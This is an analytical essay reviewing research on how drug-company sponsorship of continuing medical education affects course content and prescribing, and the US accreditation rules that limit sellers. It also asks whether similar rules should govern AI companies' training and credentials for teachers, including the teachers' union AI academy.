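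Sponsorship can also be modest. *GPs' perceptions of their relationship with the pharmaceutical industry* (Larkin, Pericin and colleagues, 2021) is based on interviews with 22 family doctors in Ireland. A representative might pay for a meal at a small study group and talk about a product for five minutes. Companies had stands beside the coffee at conferences and hired hospital specialists to speak at their own events. One doctor imagined a company that sells vitamin D bringing in a consultant to explain why patients need it. The consultant could help the company without ever telling anyone to prescribe its brand.

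Most of the Irish doctors said their own groups kept companies from setting the agenda. One doctor, whose group had complete control over content and speakers, thought companies still paid to gain a "general association" in the minds of a few important practices.

### What sponsored courses taught

In the best-known early study of course content, *The Impact of Drug Company Funding on the Content of Continuing Medical Education* (1986), Bowman analysed two courses on calcium channel blockers, drugs for high blood pressure and heart disease. A different company had funded each course, and the university that ran them already had guidelines meant to prevent bias.

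The sponsor's drug accounted for 31 per cent of drug mentions in one course and 60 per cent in the other. Speakers in both courses described good effects more often for the sponsor's drug than for its rivals. In the first course they also described bad effects more often for the rivals, and in the second they more often called the rivals' effects equivocal. The few direct comparisons usually favoured the sponsor's drug.

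A count of mentions is weak evidence of sponsor influence by itself, since speakers may talk most about the best or most widely used drug. Bowman's design partly deals with this, because both courses covered the same group of drugs and the favoured drug differed with the sponsor. If one drug had been better, speakers should have favoured it in both courses. But two courses at one university are a very small sample. A company may also choose to fund courses whose speakers already like its drug, which would produce the same figures even if the sponsor had no effect on what they said.

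### What doctors prescribed afterwards

*Changes in Drug Prescribing Patterns Related to Commercial Company Funding of Continuing Medical Education* (Bowman and Pearle, 1988) compares what doctors said they prescribed around the time of a course with what they said six months later. It covers three courses, each funded mostly by one company. According to a review by Spurling and colleagues (2010), *Information from Pharmaceutical Companies and the Quality, Quantity, and Cost of Physicians' Prescribing*, prescriptions for the sponsor's drug rose by 5.6 per cent after the first course, 12.4 per cent after the second and 18.7 per cent after the third. Doctors also prescribed more of some competing drugs, but the sponsors' products gained most overall.

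These figures rest on doctors' own reports, and many of the 374 doctors did not return the forms. For the second course, 49 per cent replied beforehand and 43 per cent afterwards. Bowman and Pearle could match each doctor's answers from before and after only for the third course, where they had 121 pairs. They also had no comparison group of doctors who did not attend.

In *The effects of pharmaceutical firm enticements on physician prescribing patterns*, Orlowski and Wateska (1992) used a hospital pharmacy's records instead of self-reports. Two companies had each invited ten of the hospital's doctors on an all-expenses-paid trip to a sunny resort for a symposium on a new drug. Both drugs were intravenous and only for hospital patients, so the pharmacy's stock showed how much doctors used. They tracked each drug for 22 months before its symposium and 17 months after. Average use of the first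 drug, an antibiotic, rose from 81 units to 272, and average use of the second, a heart drug, rose from 34 to 87.

New drugs often spread quickly even when doctors aren't given a beach trip. The study therefore compared the hospital with large hospitals across the country, where use had changed significantly less. That makes it stronger than a plain before-and-after comparison. But it followed only one hospital and two drugs, and the records covered everyone who prescribed there, not just the 20 guests. The companies may also have invited doctors from a hospital that was about to adopt the drugs anyway. The figures also can't separate the effect of the lectures from the effect of the holiday.

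A talk on Lyme disease shows how sponsored teaching can both help and mislead. In a study described by Spurling and colleagues, some trainee doctors at a hospital attended the talk and others did not, and both groups later answered questions about treatment. For patients with a serious heart complication, the sponsor's drug was the right choice, and those who had attended were much more likely to pick it. For mild disease, the right choice was a suitable antibiotic in tablet form, which none of the 22 attendees chose, compared with 21 per cent of the 53 who had not attended. The talk seems to have taught them when to use the drug but not when to choose something else. With only 22 attendees, though, a few different answers would have noticeably changed the results.

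*Contact between Doctors and the Pharmaceutical Industry* (Lieb and Scheurich, 2014) had better data on prescriptions, because it linked questionnaire replies from 160 of 1,386 Bavarian doctors surveyed to a year of each doctor's actual prescribing. It compared 62 doctors who never attended sponsored continuing medical education with 95 who attended at least rarely.

| | Never attended sponsored CME | Attended |
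|---|---|---|
| Patented brands, as a share of drug spending | 41% | 48% |
| Generics, as a share of spending where a generic existed | 83% | 76% |
| Spending per patient on brands whose patent had expired | €27 | €44 |

A generic is a copy of a drug whose patent has expired, and it usually costs less than the brand. Paying for the brand when a generic exists is often a waste, so the last two rows suggest that the doctors who stayed away were more careful with money.

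The difference could easily come from the kind of doctor who stays away. Some of those who refused to see sales representatives called the visits "pure advertising", and one belonged to a group that campaigns against free lunches from industry. Such doctors would probably favour generics whatever courses they attended. The comparison also did not adjust for specialty, although the sample mixed general practitioners with psychiatrists, neurologists and a few cardiologists, who prescribe different drugs. Only 11.5 per cent of the doctors replied.

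The same survey also shows how misleading such comparisons can be. Practices that saw sales representatives at least twice a week wrote about 11,300 prescriptions in the year, and the others about 8,900. The gap disappeared when Lieb and Scheurich divided by the number of patients. The practices with more visits had more patients, which perhaps gave representatives more reason to call on them.

### What the reviews could establish

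Wazana (2000), in *Physicians and the pharmaceutical industry*, reviewed 29 studies of doctors' dealings with drug companies. Sponsored courses highlighted the sponsor's drugs more than other courses did. Doctors who attended them, or who accepted money for travel or lodging, prescribed more of the sponsor's drugs. The review became a standard reference, but few of the studies dealt with courses, and one person extracted all the data.

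In 2008, Ronald Cervero and Jiang He reviewed the research for the body that accredits American continuing medical education (CME) and concluded that there was no good evidence for or against bias in commercially supported courses. Carlat Psychiatry Blog's *Using CME to Build Market Share* (2008) accused them of dismissing 29 damning studies by switching the outcome they were looking for. The two sides disagreed partly about what counts as evidence. A study showing that free meals change prescribing is a reason to suspect sponsored courses, but it doesn't measure the courses' effect. The blog acknowledged that only three studies had measured how industry-funded CME affected prescribing, and that Bowman and Pearle's predated the current rules on commercial support.

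Two years later, Spurling and colleagues found eight studies that related company-sponsored meetings to how often doctors prescribed a drug. Five found that doctors who attended prescribed more, and three found no clear link. The reviewers did not calculate an overall effect for company promotion because the results varied too much between studies.

*Association between physicians' interaction with pharmaceutical companies and their clinical practices* (Brax, Fadlallah and colleagues, 2017) combined six studies. Doctors who had contact with a company had 2.52 times the odds of prescribing the promoted drug (95 per cent interval 1.82 to 3.50). If 20 in 100 doctors without such contact prescribe a drug, that ratio means about 39 in 100 doctors with contact would prescribe it.

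Brax and colleagues rated the evidence as moderate in quality. Thirteen of their 19 studies were cross-sectional, meaning they compared different doctors at one point in time. Only four of the 19 covered industry-funded courses or travel. None measured whether patients became healthier or sicker.

### How far the link is causal

Drug companies choose which doctors to invite, and doctors choose which courses to take, so those who attend may already prescribe differently from those who don't. Suppose one doctor writes 40 prescriptions a month for a drug, and its maker invites her to a dinner lecture. Another writes 10 and gets no invitation. Over the following months, the drug becomes more popular everywhere. The guest now writes 44 prescriptions a month and the other doctor 12, but most of that gap existed before the lecture.

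- A cross-sectional study compares 44 with 12 and finds a gap of 32.
- A before-and-after study of the guest finds a rise of four.
- A study that follows both doctors subtracts the uninvited doctor's rise of two from the guest's rise of four, which leaves two.

With many doctors and many months, researchers estimate the last figure from an equation such as

prescriptions = doctor's usual level + general trend that month + *b* × (company contact) + error

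The first term removes lasting differences between doctors, such as how busy their practices are or how much they favor new drugs. The second removes trends that affect the drug everywhere. *b* is the remaining change associated with the contact itself.

An early study by Natalie Mizik and Robert Jacobson tracked 74,075 American doctors monthly for two years. Spurling and colleagues report that one extra visit from a sales representative was associated with 1.56, 0.32 and 0.15 new prescriptions for the three drugs studied. For the third drug, a company would need six or seven visits to gain one prescription, so a few visits evidently don't lead a doctor to prescribe a drug reliably.

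Since 2013, drug companies in the United States have had to report most payments to doctors, including meals, which has made better studies possible. In *Drug Firms' Payments and Physicians' Prescribing Behavior in Medicare Part D* (2021), Carey, Lieber and Miller linked payment records from 2013 to 2015 to prescriptions under Medicare, the public insurance for older Americans. Doctors prescribed more of a company's drug in the months just after a payment. Before the payment, their prescribing had followed the same trend as that of unpaid doctors, so the companies were not simply paying doctors who were already prescribing more of the drug.

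There is good evidence that drug company payments to doctors cause some extra prescribing, though a doctor who has just decided to try a drug may also be more willing to have lunch with its representative. Carey, Lieber and Miller found that paid doctors shifted towards slightly less effective drugs, but the difference was too small to matter much for patients. When five major drugs lost their patents, paid doctors moved patients to generics as quickly as unpaid ones.

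Restrictions on marketing give another way to test the link, because a hospital's policy applies to keen and reluctant doctors alike. DAIC's *Prescribing Patterns Change Following Direct Marketing Restrictions* (2017) reports on an analysis of 16.1 million prescriptions. After teaching hospitals limited marketing by drug companies, their doctors prescribed fewer of the promoted drugs and more of the unpromoted drugs in the same classes. Compared with similar doctors elsewhere, the promoted drugs' share fell by less than two percentage points, from about 19 per cent. The hospitals may also have been changing in other ways, such as teaching more about drug costs.

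Randomised trials would be more convincing, but there are very few. Two in Spurling and colleagues' review tested visits by company representatives who were working with a health authority or a university. The visits did not clearly change prescribing in either trial. In one, the odds of prescribing the recommended drug were 1.04 times as high with visits as without, but the confidence interval ran from 0.83 to 1.31, so a modest effect remains possible. The visits also had a different purpose from ordinary sales calls, promoting a cheaper drug in one trial and better prescribing generally in the other.

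| Study | Contact | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman and Pearle | Sponsored courses | Same courses' attendees, before and after, by self-report | Sponsor's drug up 5.6 to 18.7% |
| Orlowski and Wateska | Paid trips to symposia | One hospital before and after, set against national use | Use up 3.4-fold and 2.6-fold |
| Lieb and Scheurich | Sponsored CME | Attenders and non-attenders in one year | Patented brands 48% of spending, against 41% |
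| Mizik and Jacobson | Sales visits | Same doctors, monthly for two years | 0.15 to 1.56 new prescriptions a visit |
| DAIC | Limits on marketing | Doctors before and after, with others as controls | Promoted drugs' share down by less than 2 points |

The effects in the table are measured in different units, so they can only be ranked roughly. The best-controlled studies tend to find small effects, while the largest effect comes from a study of a free holiday at a single hospital. Company contact probably causes some extra prescribing. The evidence on courses is older and more limited, and a lecture may affect prescribing more or less than a lunch does.

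A small effect on prescribing can still be worth paying for. If a drug earns $1 billion a year, a 2 per cent rise in sales is worth $20 million. For a doctor who prescribes the drug 50 times a month, the same rise is one extra prescription a month.

### Why doctors don't notice it

Doctors could hardly detect such a change by reviewing their own decisions, and many are confident that none has occurred. *Of principles and pens* (Steinman et al., 2001) surveyed first- and second-year trainee doctors at a university hospital, and 105 of 117 replied. Sixty-one per cent said that industry promotions and contacts did not influence their own prescribing, but only 16 per cent thought other doctors were equally unaffected.

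Any one of these trainees could be right, but they can't all be. If 61 per cent were immune, most of their colleagues would be too, and far more than 16 per cent should have said so. The trainees overestimated their own immunity, underestimated their colleagues', or both.

Some trainees accepted gifts they considered inappropriate. All 13 who thought it inappropriate to accept lunch at a conference had accepted one, and all 18 who thought the same of pens had accepted pens. The trainees also judged gifts more by their price than by their educational value.

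Before the seminars, all but one of the doctors invited to the resorts denied that the trip would influence them, according to *How Psychological Research Can Inform Policies for Dealing with Conflicts of Interest*, the psychologist Dana's appendix to the Institute of Medicine's report on conflicts of interest. Being asked should have put them on their guard, but use of both drugs rose anyway. The pharmacy records covered the whole hospital, so they can't show whether any particular doctor who attended prescribed more.

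Doctors' own reports of how much companies influenced them were a poor guide to how they prescribed. Most of the Irish doctors thought that companies affected their prescribing without their noticing, and in Bavaria 42 per cent thought representatives influenced them occasionally or frequently. But in Lieb and Scheurich's data, the doctors who admitted influence prescribed much like those who denied it. Trust in representatives was more closely linked to prescribing. Doctors who believed that representatives usually gave them accurate information spent €44 per patient on brands with expired patents, compared with €31 among doctors who did not.

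Jason Dana and the economist George Loewenstein argued in *A Social Science Perspective on Gifts to Physicians From Industry* (2003) that most of this bias is unconscious and unintended. People who stand to gain from a conclusion give more weight to evidence for it without realising, so a sincere, conscientious doctor can still be biased. Limits on the size of gifts make sense if companies are bribing doctors, but they do less good if small gifts also influence doctors who would never take a bribe.

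Dana's later appendix describes the experiments behind this view. In one, researchers gave pairs of people the same documents from a real lawsuit and made one the plaintiff and the other the defendant. The two bargained over a settlement, and both lost more money the longer they took. Before bargaining, each privately predicted what a neutral judge would award and was paid for accuracy. Plaintiffs predicted much higher awards than defendants did, and the pairs whose predictions differed most were the least likely to settle.

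Participants in this experiment gained nothing by predicting wrongly. Their predictions were secret, so they couldn't be used in bargaining, and a fair view of the case would have earned both sides more. In a second version, participants settled far more often when they learned which side they were on only after reading the documents. The bias seems to have entered while participants in the first version were reading, because they already knew which conclusion they wanted.

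According to Dana, people ask whether they *can* believe a claim they like, and accept it for one good reason. When they dislike a claim, they ask whether they *must* believe it, and look for a reason not to. A doctor who has enjoyed a sponsor's hospitality might start prescribing its drug after one favourable trial, but want several trials before giving up a familiar drug.

Researchers explained the bias to the bargainers and checked that they had understood, but settlements hardly improved. The bargainers learned to see bias in their opponents, while those who admitted that they might be biased themselves greatly underestimated how much. Other experiments found the same pattern, known as the bias blind spot, for a range of biases. People look inward for signs of bias, find none because the process isn't conscious, and conclude that they are objective. They judge others by their circumstances,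 which is often the better method.

Applying the laboratory results to doctors is an inference, because the bargainers were not doctors and were not attending a lecture. Dana acknowledges that medical researchers did not set out to test for unintentional bias, and says only that the medical findings fit the psychological ones. Some doctors may also know that a free trip affects them and prefer not to say so on a questionnaire.

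### Why participants' ratings can't settle the matter

Course organisers commonly ask participants whether a course was free of commercial bias, and participants nearly always say yes. *The Effect of Industry Support on Participants' Perceptions of Bias in Continuing Medical Education* (Kawczak, Carey and colleagues, 2010) examined ratings from 346 activities at the Cleveland Clinic, with more than 95,000 participants. Very few participants reported bias, and they were no more likely to do so when companies had helped to pay for the activity. Smaller studies have had similar results. *Development and implementation of a continuing medical education program* (Papadakis, Anastasaki and colleagues, 2023) tested a 90-minute online course on fatty liver disease with general practitioners in Crete, and 26 of 27 said they felt it was free of commercial bias.

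Those ratings are evidence that speakers did not openly push a product, since some participants would surely have objected if they had. But most of the bias that researchers worry about is harder for participants to notice.

Participants can easily miss what a course leaves out. A lecture on three new diabetes drugs may describe all three fairly and never mention that an old, cheap one works as well for most patients. Only someone who already knew about the older drug would notice the omission, and people attend courses on subjects they don't yet know well. *Interactions between physicians and the pharmaceutical industry* (Fickweiler, Fickweiler and Urbach, 2017) describes a study in which doctors often failed to notice incorrect statements by drug representatives, which should be easier to catch than an omission.

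A small course also has too few participants for the number of bias complaints to show whether it is slanted. If 2 per cent of participants complain of bias at a fair course and 5 per cent at a slanted one, a fair course with 27 participants would get at most one complaint about nine times in ten, and a slanted course of the same size about six times in ten.

People may also hesitate to criticise a free course they hope to attend again, and they seem readier to suspect sponsored courses in general. *Chinese physician perceptions regarding industry support of continuing medical education programs* (Stephenson, Qian and colleagues, 2019) reports a survey of doctors at a kidney conference in Hangzhou. Nearly half said that industry-supported courses tend to favour the companies that pay, yet 68 per cent preferred such courses and only 5 per cent preferred courses without industry support. Doctors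 can therefore expect bias and still prefer a sponsored course. Only 24 per cent of the doctors replied, and the question concerned courses in general, so the figures can't show that the Cleveland participants were wrong.

Bowman's method is better suited to the question, because it compares what speakers said about the sponsor's drug with what they said about other drugs. An independent reviewer could also compare a whole course with the published evidence, including evidence on treatments the speakers didn't mention. Such a review costs more than a tick-box form, which may be why organisers rely on the form.

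### What happens when speakers disclose their ties

If doctors can't see the bias themselves, it seems sensible to tell them where it might come from. A speaker who has taken money from a company usually shows a slide saying so. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested disclosure in an experiment with a jar of coins.

Estimators had to guess how much money was in a jar that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Advisers examined the jar closely and sent them a written suggestion. The estimators earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator guessed accurately, so they had no reason to mislead anyone. Others earned more when the estimator guessed high. Some estimators with these advisers learned exactly how the adviser was paid, and the rest did not.

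Advisers with no conflict suggested about $16 on average, those with a hidden conflict about $20, and those with a disclosed conflict about $24, so disclosure made the advice worse. The estimators' average guesses were about $14, $17 and $18 respectively. Estimators who knew of the conflict discounted the advice by roughly $3 more than those who didn't, but disclosure had raised the advice by $4. As a result, their guesses were further from the truth and they earned less.

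Cain and colleagues give two reasons for the advisers' behaviour. Once advisers had warned people, they felt free to exaggerate, which psychologists call moral licensing. They also expected listeners to discount their advice, so they gave higher figures to compensate. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examined both mechanisms in further experiments.

A disclosure reveals a speaker's financial tie but not its effect on what the speaker says. A doctor who reads that a speaker has consulted for six companies cannot tell how much to discount the claimed benefit of a drug. Disclosure can also make advice harder to refuse. *The Burden of Disclosure*, by Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, reports six experiments in which people trusted an adviser less after a disclosure but could feel more pressure to comply, because they now knew what the adviser stood to gain. Turning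 the advice down would mean denying the adviser the money or appearing to accuse them of dishonesty.

Later work is more mixed. Disclosure may do most good by discouraging people from acquiring a conflict of interest in the first place. The Association for Psychological Science's *No Conflict* describes an experiment by Sunita Sah and Loewenstein in which some advisers could choose how they were paid. Without disclosure, most chose the arrangement that paid them more, in which they profited at the client's expense. Far fewer did when they knew they would have to disclose it. By this reasoning, requiring speakers to disclose company money could lead some specialists to turn it down, a benefit that studies of the audience alone would miss.

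Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosing a conflict of interest reduced bias among advisers who thought the norm was to put clients first, and increased it among those who thought the norm was to look after themselves. Medicine has a strong norm of putting patients first, so doctors who disclose might become more careful. That norm may be weaker, though, when doctors are lecturing to colleagues instead of advising patients.

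Having to disclose a conflict of interest can also reduce trust in advisers who give good advice. *Conflict of Interest Disclosure With High-Quality Advice* (Sah and Feiler, 2020) found this effect in six experiments with 1,766 people. Many earlier experiments had tested disclosure only with bad advice. A specialist with industry money may be the person who knows a new drug best, so an audience that dismisses everything the specialist says could miss useful information. Another experiment, *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, found that advisers' concern for their reputation reduced biased advice, but only when nobody disclosed the conflict.

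Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, doubt that the more hopeful results on disclosure carry over to medicine. They argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. People know how to respond to a liar, but a doctor giving a lecture usually believes what they are saying and so shows none of the signs that would make the audience suspicious. A disclosure slide therefore helps less when the speaker's bias is sincere.

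*The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023), a research review, recommends involving an outside third party and encouraging listeners to deliberate before they act. For a course, that could mean having someone without industry ties comment right after the talk and tell the audience which claims to discount, which a disclosure slide can't do.

### The case for industry money

Doctors have practical reasons for wanting industry money, since without it some courses would cost more and others wouldn't exist. China requires its two million doctors to earn 25 CME credits a year, and many of them are poorly paid. Stephenson and colleagues suggest that industry support may let doctors attend good courses they could not otherwise afford. Of the 96 doctors in their survey who expressed a preference, 93 thought courses should accept company money if it reduced the cost. But this support can also make doctors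 feel indebted to the companies. One of the Irish doctors felt obliged to talk to the representatives at a meeting because it would not have happened without them.

Defenders also say that companies can fund medical education without controlling it. Psychiatric News quotes Norman Kahn, then head of a council of American medical specialty societies, as saying that they could use drug company money without compromise if their programmes were free of company influence and disclosed their sponsors. Maureen Doyle-Scharff, of Pfizer's medical education group, thought that many complaints about marketing were out of date. Both had an interest in the arrangement continuing, but the practices behind the most alarming figures, such as free trips to resorts, do date from the 1980s.

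The medical argument for promotion is that it can spread useful treatments. A company has the money and the motive to tell every doctor about a new drug, and if the drug is better than the old one, patients benefit when doctors hear about it sooner and prescribe it more. The trainees who heard the Lyme disease talk were better at choosing the right treatment for the heart complication. A few of the Irish doctors believed that companies influenced them only for the better. Fickweiler and colleagues list a study of 72,114 doctors which found that limits on sales visits affected the flow of both good and bad news about drugs, so keeping companies out can also keep out information that doctors need.

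Most of the research can't rule out that industry-funded education improved prescribing, because it counts prescriptions and doesn't measure patients' health. A 12 per cent rise in the use of a heart drug might mean that doctors are overusing it, or that they had been using too little. The strongest evidence against industry money is therefore on quality and waste, such as the findings on mild Lyme cases and on Bavarian doctors' spending on brand-name drugs whose patents had expired, though both studies were small. In contrast, Carey, Lieber and Miller found that payments barely changed the effectiveness of the drugs doctors chose, but their study dealt mostly with meals.

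Fugh-Berman regards industry-funded education as promotion whatever the rules, which is a strong claim to rest on studies this limited. A weaker version is hard to dispute. Companies probably expected a return when they raised their support for American CME from $310 million in 1998 to $1.2 billion in 2007, according to figures from Stephenson and colleagues. The return might come from goodwill or from faster uptake of good drugs, as well as from bias.

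Running medical courses without industry money is difficult. *Cologne Consensus Conference* (Simper, 2016) summarises a 2015 conference talk on the problem by Klaus Lieb, who co-wrote the Bavarian study. Lieb spoke for the German Medical Association's drug commission, which wanted its courses to have no industry funding and no speakers with significant industry ties. The commission struggled to find experts who had few contacts with companies, and to pay for the courses when doctors were used to attending them free.

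## Rules that keep sellers from controlling professional education

In American medicine, companies that make health products may help pay for accredited courses but may not run them, which is a looser rule than the German drug commission wanted. The Accreditation Council for Continuing Medical Education (ACCME) first adopted rules of this kind in 1992, and eight accrediting bodies in the health professions have adopted the current version. The teaching profession doesn't seem to have an equivalent, so an AI company can design and teach a course on its own product, examine the participants and issue the credential.

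### How the American rules work

Under ACCME's *Eligibility* rule, a company can't award credit if its main business is making, marketing or selling healthcare products used by or on patients. This includes drug companies, device manufacturers and makers of health wearables. Hospitals, universities, medical societies and publishers are eligible, even if they make a profit. An ineligible company can't set up an accredited subsidiary, however carefully it separates the two businesses, or organise a course jointly with an accredited university.

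Take the earlier example of a university course on high blood pressure with a $40,000 grant from a drug maker. Under ACCME's *Standards for Integrity and Independence in Accredited Continuing Education* (2020), the process goes roughly like this:

1. The university asks everyone who will plan or teach the course to list their financial ties to ineligible companies over the past 24 months, however small.
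2. It excludes anyone who owns or works for such a company.
3. For everyone else, such as a professor who has advised the drug's maker, it works out which ties bear on the subject and takes steps to stop them slanting the course.
4. The university and the company sign an agreement before the course starts. The university alone decides how to spend the money. It can pay speakers or lower the fee for everyone, but it can't pay for doctors' travel or hotels.
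5. Before the teaching begins, the university tells the doctors who paid and which speakers have ties. It gives the company's name but not its logo.
6. The company may have a stand at the event, but it must keep its marketing out of the teaching room for 30 minutes before and after each session.

The limit on travel money would rule out an accredited version of the resort trips that Orlowski and Wateska studied. The company also can't distribute the course, and the university can't give the company attendees' names without their consent.

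Company employees can still teach in a few situations. They may teach subjects unrelated to their employer's business, and they may cover basic science or research methods if they give no advice on patient care. Technicians from a device company may also teach doctors to use a device safely, as long as they don't recommend whether or when to use it.

### What companies paid for in 2025

Accredited providers took in about $3.85 billion in 2025, 54 per cent of it from registration fees (ACCME, 2026). Commercial support, meaning money or goods from ineligible companies, came to $842 million, or 22 per cent.

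Company support went to 7.3 per cent of activities, but those activities accounted for 23 per cent of physician interactions (one doctor taking part in one activity counts as one interaction). Supported activities averaged about 290 interactions each, and the others about 75. The average supported activity received nearly $48,000. The 23 per cent is a better guide to how many doctors company support reaches than the 7.3 per cent, which ACCME presents as a sign that such support is limited.

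Another $847 million came from advertising and exhibits. ACCME counts this money separately and does not assign it to particular courses, so a course with no commercial support may still be part of a conference that depends on fees from company stands. The two sources together make up 44 per cent of income, though some advertisers may not make health products.

Companies gave $1.2 billion in commercial support in 2007 and about 30 per cent less in 2025, even before adjusting for inflation. The rules may have made courses less attractive to companies, or companies may have found cheaper ways to reach doctors.

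There is little evidence on whether the rules keep bias out, and most studies of sponsored courses are older than the current rules. The rules control who speaks and who spends the money, but not which courses companies choose to support. Of the 150 providers on which ACCME made accreditation decisions in 2025, only 1 per cent were put on probation or lost their accreditation. That could mean nearly everyone complies or that ACCME rarely punishes those who don't. The most common problem it found was how providers handled speakers' ties to industry.

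Providers also know little about what their courses achieve. In 2025, 95 per cent of activities measured learners' competence, but only 39 per cent measured their performance at work and 12 per cent measured patients' health.

### Whether an AI company could award medical credit

ACCME lists "software or game developers" and electronic health records companies as examples of eligible organisations. An AI company could read this as permission to apply for accreditation and give doctors credit for a course in its own product. It might still be ineligible, because ACCME excludes device makers and some medical software is legally a device.

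Under ACCME's rule, a start-up with a medical device is eligible until it begins seeking approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for example by filing a premarket notification. A start-up that sells software for finding tumours on scans could therefore lose its eligibility by filing, even though its software had not changed.

An AI tool that answers doctors' questions is harder to classify. Doctors use it and patients may never see it, so it may not count as a product "used by or on patients". If its maker sells advertising to drug companies, the maker looks a little like a marketing firm with ineligible clients, which ACCME excludes, but just as much like a medical publisher, which ACCME accepts.

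Large technology companies are hard to classify under these rules. Google's main business isn't healthcare, so it would be eligible by the basic definition. However, according to ACCME's self-assessment, ACCME would probably treat a whole organisation as ineligible if any part of it sells healthcare products used by patients. Google sells Fitbit activity trackers, which are arguably health wearables. ACCME has sole discretion over such cases and will review a company's structure for a fee.

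The classification matters because most of the safeguards apply only to ineligible companies. If ACCME treated an AI company as an ordinary software developer, the company's employees could plan and teach an accredited course on its product, and the standards would not require them to disclose their employment as a financial tie. The ban on marketing in accredited education would still apply to them, as it does to everyone, but teaching a product is hard to distinguish from promoting it, especially if the course never mentions a rival.

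ACCME has recently paid more attention to AI, though mainly as a way of delivering courses. Its *Guidance on the Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence*, published in January 2026, bars advertisers and sponsors from influencing any AI system that makes recommendations in accredited education. It also requires experienced clinicians to oversee any system that answers learners' questions in real time.

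In April the council went further with ACCME's *Urgent Alert on the Use of AI in Accredited CE* (2026). A university that uses an AI company's system in a course is solely responsible for what the system tells doctors, and can't pass that responsibility to the company. It has to:

- test the system's answers on defined clinical cases before doctors use it, and again when the model or prompts change;
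- name a clinician who can stop the activity;
- tell doctors about the system's limits;
- get access to records of what the AI told them.

ACCME can suspend the accreditation of a provider that fails to do this. The alert also bars product advertising while doctors are taking part, which is directly relevant to advertising-funded tools that give doctors credit for searches. Searches for credit made up only 62 of more than 242,000 activities in 2025 but produced 3.7 million interactions, though an older reference work could account for many of those interactions.

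Neither document settles whether an AI company can itself be accredited.

### How far the comparison with medicine holds

ACCME's rules rest on several features of drug companies and doctors, and AI companies and teachers share only some of them.

Drug companies supply about a fifth of the income of accredited medical education, and doctors' fees supply more than half. OpenAI and Google pay for nearly all of their teacher courses. In this respect, the case for rules is stronger in AI, because a course that depends on a single seller has no other paying customer to please. In both professions, the person who takes the course usually doesn't pay for the product. Insurers pay for most of the cost of a drug and school districts pay for chatbots, so doctors and teachers have little reason to notice the price.

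**Who issues the credential.** The AI case is stronger here too, because a drug company can't award medical credit, while an AI company can issue its own badge. But doctors often need their credits to keep a licence, and teachers generally don't need an AI badge. A voluntary badge gives a company much less power over a profession than control of a licensing requirement would. That would change if states counted company badges towards renewing a teacher's licence or districts made them compulsory.

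Medical courses and AI literacy courses differ in whether the product is the subject. A doctor takes a course on blood pressure to learn about a disease, so bias towards one drug is a hidden distortion of the subject. A teacher who takes a course called ChatGPT Foundations for Teachers can see whose product it covers. That openness makes deception less of a worry, and it makes a ban on company teaching harder to justify, because the company knows its product best.

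Training on medical devices is a closer comparison. ACCME lets a manufacturer's technician show surgeons how to operate a device but leaves others to decide whether to use it. Under a similar rule for AI, an OpenAI employee could teach teachers how to upload a document and write a prompt, but someone else would teach them which tasks to give to a chatbot.

The line between teaching how to use a product and advising when to use it would be harder to draw for a chatbot than for a surgical device, because using a chatbot safely largely means knowing when not to trust it. An OpenAI instructor who warns teachers not to let ChatGPT mark essays unsupervised is advising them on when to use it, and forbidding that would be perverse. A better rule might let companies teach the limits of their products but prevent them from being the only source of advice on whether to use them.

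When a doctor chooses a bad drug or a teacher uses AI to make a bad lesson, most of the harm falls on a patient or pupil who had no part in the choice. A bad drug can do severe and permanent harm, while a teacher can usually correct a flawed worksheet the next day. The case for applying these rules to AI credentials is therefore weaker for lesson planning, but not for a chatbot that advises on drug doses.

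The case for such rules is stronger for AI than for drugs in another way. The FDA requires evidence that a new drug is safe and effective before its maker can sell it. Schools buy AI tools that no regulator has tested for teaching, so more depends on teachers' judgment.

Researchers could study drug companies' influence on prescribing because prescriptions leave records and American law makes the companies report their payments to doctors. AI companies have detailed records of who took their courses and how those people used their products afterwards, but outsiders don't. A school also chooses a chatbot only once every few years, and several people make the decision, so researchers have far less to analyse than thousands of prescriptions. Bias from AI courses could therefore be as large as in medicine but much harder to detect.

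When ACCME adopted its first standards in 1992, the main evidence on courses was a handful of small studies, and the best-controlled work on company payments came almost 30 years later. ACCME based the rules on the conflict of interest itself. One could make the same argument for AI, but the consequences of being wrong would be different. Universities and hospitals could go on teaching medicine with less company money, whereas many teachers have no AI training except what companies provide.

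Overall, the comparison supports barring sellers from running the test and issuing the credential more strongly than it supports barring them from teaching.

### The teachers' union academy

The National Academy for AI Instruction, which the American Federation of Teachers (AFT) announced in July 2025, is the largest attempt to separate funding from teaching. Three AI companies fund it, and the union runs it. According to CBS News, Microsoft committed $12.5 million, OpenAI $10 million over five years, and Anthropic $500,000 for the first year, a total of $23 million.

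The academy is based in Manhattan and offers free workshops, online courses and hands-on sessions to the union's 1.8 million members, starting with schoolteachers. The AFT said it would offer "credential pathways" and continuing education credits, and aimed to support 400,000 educators, about a tenth of American teachers, in five years. At that scale, the funding would come to $57.50 per educator, which is enough for short courses but not for a program like Carnegie Mellon's nine-week course.

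The idea came from Roy Bahat, a union member who runs Bloomberg's venture capital arm and joined the academy's board. AFT described the programme's designers as "leading AI experts and experienced educators" and said that a coalition of public and private stakeholders would help the union lead it, which left some doubt about how much say the companies would have. In its *National Academy for AI Instruction FAQs*, the union says that teachers, school staff and other members are shaping the curriculum.

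Critics suspected that the companies expected something in return for their funding. Fortune's *Why OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic are funding millions in teacher training* (2025) reported that the union gets training and the companies get a chance to make inroads into schools. In Route Fifty's *Will new AI academy help teachers or just improve tech's bottom line?* (2025), Benjamin Riley, who founded a think tank on AI and learning, thought the union should be helping teachers understand how pupils learn and asking whether AI would improve children's education at all. Critics worried that the academy could devalue teaching and turn schools into customers.

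Riley's objection would hold even if no company had a role in writing the syllabus. An academy for AI instruction is based on the assumption that teachers should learn to use AI. If the union had raised the same $23 million with no conditions, it might have spent the money on reading instruction.

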